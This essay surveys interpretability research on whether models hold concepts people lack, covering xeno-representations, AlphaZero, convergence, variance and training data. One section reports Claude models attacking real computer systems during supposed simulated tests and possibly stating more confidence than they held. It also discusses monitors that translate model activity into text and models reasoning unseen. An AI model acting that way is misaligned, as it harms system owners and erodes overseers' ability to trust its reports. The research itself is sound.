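Othello-GPT's concepts have everyday names once someone thinks of them. A model-native concept is a distinction that a model encodes and uses but that people may have no ready word for. Pierucci and colleagues use the term xeno-representations for an extreme kind, for which people have no adequate concept at all. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the set of distinctions that people can relate to their own concepts, then xeno-representations are the distinctions in M but not in H.

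Their formal argument compares the number of properties with the number of descriptions. They treat a property as any set of internal states, so a model with N possible states has 2^N properties. A description is a finite string of symbols. A toy network of 20 on-off units has 2^20 states, or about a million, and therefore 2^1,048,576 properties. If each character is one of 128, there are only about 2^70,000 texts of up to 10,000 characters, so almost all the properties have no description that short. If a model has infinitely many states, some properties have no finite description of any length, because finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the sets of states are too numerous for any such list.

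The counting argument can't show that a trained model uses an indescribable property. Its arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to a row of 20 light switches. Nearly all of the properties it counts are arbitrary lists of states that have nothing in common, and nothing uses them. A trained network computes only a tiny selection, and all of those have finite descriptions because the network's weights are a finite list of numbers. "States in which this neuron's output exceeds 0.5" is an exact description, though it may mean nothing to anyone. Counting sets also doesn't establish whether a property has a short description that a person would understand, which is what matters.

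Pierucci and colleagues accept much of this. They say that most sets of states represent nothing, that real networks have finitely many states, and that whether xeno-representations exist is an empirical question. Their stronger argument is that researchers have mostly used instruments that detect human concepts, so the failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. This would explain why interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts even though nothing in a network's design restricts it to them. They compare this puzzle to the Fermi paradox, which asks why nobody has seen signs of extraterrestrials in such a large universe.

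The proposed experiments would start from the model and leave interpretation until last. Researchers would look for a structure that recurs in many contexts, change it, and measure the effect on the model's output. The effect could be as odd as making the first and fifteenth words of a text both more likely to contain an "a". Researchers would compare it with the effects of random changes of the same size, then repeat the test on new data using a procedure fixed in advance. These checks are needed because anyone who searches through thousands of structures and effects would find some striking pairs by chance. If a structure passed them but attempts to label it gave weak or conflicting results, it would be a candidate for a structure with no matching human concept.

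The examples so far are hypothetical. In one, a feature is active for a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, a late exception to a legal rule and a branch near the end of a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all four, but the model might be making a more precise distinction. Another example considers the point halfway between the vectors for love and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. Such a midpoint always exists, but it would matter only if the model's later processing treated the region around it consistently.

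Even a successful experiment would not show whether a concept was beyond human understanding or just hadn't been named yet. In 2022, Othello-GPT's representation of the board would have looked like a reasonable candidate for a concept beyond human understanding, because it was stable, it affected the model's moves, and linear probes failed when squares were labeled "black" and "white". Linear probes later worked with the labels "mine" and "yours".

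### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

Concepts that people lack should be easier to find in a system that didn't learn from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving such positions.

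This is good evidence that a concept can be new to people and still be learnable. It also shows that people can learn a concept from examples, without a name for it. But the study covered only concepts that its method could extract, and it taught them to only four people, all among the world's best players. The players' better moves also don't prove that they learned AlphaZero's own concept, because a different idea could have led them to the same moves in those positions.

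### Models that agree with each other and with people

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, learn from human writing, which should make their concepts more like ours. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and supplies the word. After 24 worked examples, Llama 3 70B gave the exact word 89 percent of the time.

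The researchers recorded the model's activity for each description and measured which concepts lay close together. Models that did well on the task had similar arrangements, while weaker models differed from them and from each other. In Llama 3 70B, the similarities between concepts also correlated with people's ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors. In another test, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's arrangement predicted 52 percent of their choices. Guessing would get 33 percent, and disagreement between people limits any prediction to about 68 percent. Its predictions were worst when people had relied on colour or texture, which text may not describe well enough.

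These results make it unlikely that language models organise everyday objects in a completely alien way. But they don't rule out the possibility that models also have other concepts, because every item in the study came from a human vocabulary. Xu and colleagues also note that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

Models might also converge for reasons that have nothing to do with people. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. The moves contain no descriptions of the board, so the structure of the game itself is the likely cause. Similarly, two models could converge on a useful distinction that nobody has named.

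Researchers also disagree about how far models' representations converge. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models move towards one shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Pierucci and colleagues cite a challenge by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who found much weaker evidence for overall convergence after adjusting the similarity measures for model size. Different models still represented the same items as close neighbours.

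Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, asked whether distinctions that are clear to people are also clear inside models. They recorded the final-layer activity of two language models on 100 sentences about each of several subjects. The table shows the average distance between sentences from different groups, divided by the average distance within a group. A value of 1 means no separation.

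| Groups | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hateful and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation broadly follows how distinct the concepts are to people, but the evidence for this is weak. BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly more than it separated computer science from Shakespeare. The third comparison also differs from the others in topic and style, not only in ambiguity. Its two groups of tweets share a style and are all about the 2020 US election, while the groups in the first two rows have different topics. A fairer test would compare a clear and an ambiguous distinction within the same set of tweets.

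A ratio near 1 also doesn't show that the distinction is missing. Average distances depend on everything that varies between sentences, so a small but consistent difference would hardly affect them. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the reviews' sentiment was present but far less prominent than the added words. A trained probe might separate hateful tweets from the rest, but Ponde and colleagues did not train one.

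Tests on two image networks showed that what stands out to people is not always a good guide to what a network represents. Photographs of roads in India produced noticeably different activity from photographs of roads in Turkey, while photographs of sleeping and standing cats produced nearly the same activity, although anyone would see the difference at once. The networks had learned to name what is in a picture, and a cat's posture doesn't change that name.

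### Putting internal activity into words

Two recent tools don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. A natural language autoencoder turns an activity vector into a written description, then reconstructs the vector from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description has preserved. The Jacobian lens identifies patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the text. Together, these patterns, called J-space, cover the part of the model's activity that can influence its output.

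Both tools can reveal things that a model encodes but doesn't write down. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during what they were told were simulated tests. Pierucci and colleagues report that one model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from these statements alone, and found weak evidence that in some cases a model's statements were more confident than its internal state. The thought "this is probably real" can be put into English, so a good translation of the model's activity could reveal it.

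Text is less suited to distinctions that have no words. A description would have to use the nearest familiar concept, and readers might mistake that approximation for the full content. A poor reconstruction would show that something was missing, but not what. Even a good reconstruction could lack a tiny share of the activity that determines the answer. If the part that writes descriptions and the part that reads them learn together, they might come to use words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand. Pierucci and colleagues describe something similar in AI agents that started with human language and then trained to cooperate on a task. The agents' messages drifted from ordinary usage but remained useful to them.

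The Jacobian lens detects a narrower range of patterns by design, because it finds them through their effect on words. Anthropic also describes what the tools reveal in human terms. It says the autoencoder translates Claude's "thoughts" and calls J-space a "mental workspace", terms that suggest more similarity to a human mind than the methods establish.

Despite these limits, such tools now play a larger part in Anthropic's work. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activity into text has worked well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs,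 though not reliably enough for them to be the main safeguard. Another reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

Relying on human concepts is less of a problem for monitoring a model than for making an inventory of its concepts. People have already defined deception and sabotage, and a description that mentions either is useful to a monitor even if it leaves out most of what the model encodes. The reliance would still matter for safety if harmful behaviour depended on a distinction that nobody had thought to monitor, which is Pierucci and colleagues' main worry.

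Text-based tools might help to find such distinctions through what they leave out. If x is the model's activity and x̂ is the reconstruction from a written description, then the remainder is

r = x − x̂

Researchers could swap the remainders from two prompts, leave the reconstructed parts in place, and see whether the model's behaviour changed in a consistent way. If it did, the model would be using something that wasn't in the description. This might only be familiar content that didn't fit, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with longer descriptions. If the remainder kept its effect however long the description was, it would be a promising place to look for a concept that people have no words for.

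## Training experiments on which concepts networks learn

A model develops its concepts by learning to predict its training data, so the data should be a better guide to what it represents than how easy a concept is for people. Researchers have tested this idea by measuring the training data of real models and by training small networks on data they designed.

### How often a model has read a fact

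Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts that connect a subject to an object, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet. They asked whether a simple rule could stand in for the many layers a model uses to get from one to the other. If s is the activity at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o is the final activity from which the model predicts "trumpet", the relation is linear if

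o ≈ Ws + b

holds with the same W and b for all musicians. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They then used this rule to edit the activity at one subject so that the model should give another subject's answer, such as "guitar", and recorded how often the edit worked.

They also searched the roughly two trillion tokens of training text for OLMo, an open model. They counted a subject and an object as occurring together if both appeared in the same training sequence (the stretch of text the model processes at once), even if the text didn't state the fact. For GPT-J, they had to count co-occurrences within whole documents instead.

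Edits worked better for relations whose subjects and objects occurred together more often (r = 0.82). The average success rate passed 90 percent at about 1,000 joint occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

A model can recall a fact without this linear structure. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but edits worked only 44 percent of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

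If frequency shapes representations, it should be possible to estimate frequency from them. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to estimate how often terms occurred in one model's training text from how linearly that model represented relations, then applied the program to a second model. The table shows how often the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true number.

| Estimate | From linear structure | From the model's answers and confidence | Always guessing the average |
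|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, in GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects, in OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject–object pairs, in GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject–object pairs, in OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method carries over better from OLMo to GPT-J than from GPT-J to OLMo. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

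Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linear structure, because testing that would mean retraining the models on altered text. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tried this on a small scale by training GPT-2 further on altered sentences. English speakers tend to say "donated a book to the library" rather than "donated the library a book", and the experiment tripled the frequency of either the usual or the unusual pattern for a set of verbs. The two changes did not have equal and opposite effects, so GPT-2 was not simply tracking how often it saw each pattern.

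### How letters get into tokens

Frequency can't explain how a model learns which letters a token contains, because the model never receives the letters. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small models on ordinary and scrambled text. They then applied Kaushal and Mahowald's letter probe to the token embeddings, but matched the lengths of tokens with and without a given letter. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

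| Training text | Usual tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each token always replaced by the same random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| New random letters at every occurrence | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When the researchers used a normal tokenizer, the sequence of tokens carried some information about the letters inside each token, even when the letters were random. This is because the tokenizer merges neighbouring letters in a fixed order of priority, so where it cuts a word depends on the letters around the cut.

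English spelling gives further clues to a word's letters. In another test, the researchers cut words into pieces of up to three letters, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe was right 80.3 percent of the time for pieces inside a word, where the previous piece limits which letters can follow, and 50.1 percent for pieces at the start. Grammar also helps, since many adverbs end in "y".

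Sato and Sasano also found that Kaushal and Mahowald's high probe scores, such as 93.7 for GPT-J, apply only to the letter z. Across all letters, Sato and Sasano's own probe of GPT-J was 88.0 percent accurate, or 84.0 percent when they matched token length. GPT-J still represents the letters, but less clearly than the earlier score suggested.

### Two features that matter equally

A feature can be essential to a network and still account for very little of the variance in its activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard. It learned to do both perfectly on new strings, and its last step computed both answers from the same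 layer. The easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5 percent.

An invented example shows why this matters for interpretability. Suppose a layer has three independent directions of activity:

| What the direction encodes | Values | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature | 3 or −3 | 9 | 64% |
| Something no answer depends on | 2 or −2 | 4 | 29% |
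| Hard feature | 1 or −1 | 1 | 7% |

The network can answer both questions perfectly using only the signs of the first and third values. A researcher who keeps only the two largest directions retains 93 percent of the variance but loses the hard feature completely. In the real network, the two main components were enough to recover the easy answer, but accuracy on the hard answer stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

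Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness because their training penalises squared errors. In the example, leaving out the hard feature adds an error of 1, while leaving out the irrelevant direction adds 4. A linear probe with the right labels would find the hard feature easily.

The gap has several causes. Networks learn simple features first, and features learned early tend to take up more of the network's activity. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. A network can also compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, "exactly one of X and Y" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and each produces a different pattern of activity. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

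Rarer features also took up less variance, partly because a rare feature itself varies less across examples. A feature present in 10 percent of examples has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present in half of them.

The bias towards simple features also appeared in transformers, but it isn't universal. In one type of image network, shape accounted for more of the activity than colour did, although the network learned colour first. Some training settings produced a slight bias towards hard features.

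Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Representation biases* that a network trained on both an easy and a harder feature looked almost the same as one trained only on the easy feature. Some of the apparent convergence between language models could therefore come from easy features that any training would produce. Causal interventions don't solve this problem, because researchers usually intervene on patterns they have already found with methods biased towards large variance.

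### Variance in real language models

In language models, a few directions can hold most of the variance while the predictions depend on many others. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested this in GPT-2 by measuring perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Perplexity was 47 with all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Keeping only the 8 dimensions with the most variance in the middle layers preserved about 95 percent of the variance but raised perplexity to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions preserved about 99.9 percent, but perplexity was still 145.

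The largest directions in language models may not represent simple concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction holds 93 to 94 percent of the variance at two layers of Pythia-1.4B. Setting that direction aside made sparse autoencoders more consistent. At one layer, the share of their 50 main features that recurred between training runs rose from 8 to 92 percent.

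An autoencoder can reconstruct nearly all the variance in a network's activations and still leave out much of what the network encodes. The same paper describes an autoencoder for the image encoder DINOv2 that failed to reconstruct only 1.3 percent of the total variance. However, one direction made up 96.2 percent of the total, and the autoencoder left out about a third of the rest.

### How models and children learn words

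Models and people can be compared directly by the order in which they learn words. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tested four models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, on 611 words from a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. They counted a word as learned by children at the age when half of children say it, and by a model at the training step when its predictions of the word were halfway between chance and their best level.

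| Property of a word | Effect in models | Effect in children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Learned earlier | Learned earlier |
| Occurs in longer sentences | Learned later in three of four | Learned later |
| Has more letters | Learned earlier | Learned later |
| More concrete | No significant effect | Learned earlier |

Word frequency alone explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation in when models learned words, but only about 1 percent in children. The models' first words included "the", "and" and "of", and their last included "giraffe", "crayon" and "zebra". Children started with words like "ball", "dog" and "mommy", and learned "if" late although they hear it often. Chang and Bergen suggest that longer words are easier for models because these words tend to have fewer meanings.

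These models learned from books and Wikipedia, so some of the contrast may come from the text. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, removed much of that difference by training GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Frank's model of vocabulary growth implies that

odds of saying a word ∝ age^κ

If every word a child hears counts equally, κ is 1, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds that the child has learned a word. Estimates of κ from 1,841 children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five datasets. At the lowest estimate, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. For the language models, κ was around 1. Children get better at learning words, perhaps because their memory matures or because the words they know help them work out new ones.

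Two other studies suggest that "human ease" is too broad a term. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), adding the order in which models learned words to frequency, concreteness and word class did not improve predictions of when children learn those words. A model trained on adult writing can also resemble adult readers without having learned as a child does. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) found that a model's predictions of Spanish words helped to explain how adults read, but explained almost nothing about when children learn nouns.

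### A prior based on training

These results suggest a rival difficulty prior with four parts, each of which someone could estimate before looking inside a model:

| Part | How to estimate it | Where it departs from human ease |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | How much the information improves prediction | Counting characters in a line |
| Frequency | How often the relevant text occurs | "If" before "giraffe" |
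| Simplicity | How small a network can compute it | One input before a sum of four |
| Accessibility | How directly the tokens show it | Naming a word's first letter |

How much training rewards learning a concept depends on both how useful the concept is and how often it comes up, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that one token in nine is a line break in wrapped text. Knowing exactly where the breaks come would reduce a model's loss on that text by about 0.5 bits per token, where a bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If 1 percent of the training text is wrapped, the saving is 0.005 bits per token overall. Suppose also that one token in ten million states how many i's a word has, with three equally likely answers. Knowing the count would save 1.6 bits each time, but only 0.00000016 bits per token overall. Training would therefore reward the line count about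 30,000 times as much as the letter count, which fits the clear mechanism that Gurnee and colleagues found for the line count.

Predictions based on text statistics often agree with human intuition about which concepts models learn, because people wrote the text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that models learn fastest the concepts that account for most of the pattern in which words follow which contexts. In its example, the leading concept separates plants from animals, a distinction a person might also start with. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically how the arrangement of word vectors follows from which words occur together. Because people wrote the text, word embeddings also capture much of how people organize emotions, and language statistics can partly predict people's answers to questions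 about false beliefs.

Frequency becomes less informative as training goes on. *Position* (2026) summarises evidence that models across sizes and architectures first predict words from how common they are, then from the previous word, then from longer sequences. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studied how models link words to descriptions of a scene. How often the two occurred together explained the early progress, but later improvements diverged from it.

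The prior also has no agreed way to weigh its parts against each other, and researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several definitions, including needing few parameters and being readable by a linear probe before any training. Someone who chose a definition after seeing the results could explain almost any of them. The line-break calculation doesn't test the prior, because the answer was already known. A fair test would fix the estimates first, collect people's guesses about the same concepts, and compare both with results from probes and interventions.

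### From small networks to large ones

Language models of different sizes learn skills in a fairly similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They ranked the tasks by when each model first got 80 percent right, and the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.81. Models learned copying early, then changes such as capitalising a word, and later translation and multi-step tasks. The rankings agreed much less when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed one.

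Tasks that combine two skills usually appeared no earlier than either skill alone. In three cases the combination came before both parts, and all three involved naming a word's first letter, which a person would expect to be among the easiest tasks on the list.

Frequency may be a weaker predictor of whether a model represents a fact linearly when the model is large. A thousand joint occurrences in two trillion tokens is one in two billion. If the threshold were still a thousand for a model trained on ten times as much text, one in twenty billion would be enough, and many more facts would pass. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) similarly implies that longer word vectors can hold finer distinctions as well as the coarse ones that short vectors already hold.

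The bias towards simple features is harder to extrapolate to language models. Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks to output specified features that were independent of each other, whereas a language model must discover useful features that overlap. Salfati's results show that low-variance activity matters in GPT-2, but they don't identify the features it carries or show that those features are complex. Today's leading models also receive a great deal of training after they learn to predict text, and none of these experiments measures how this later training changes which concepts they represent.
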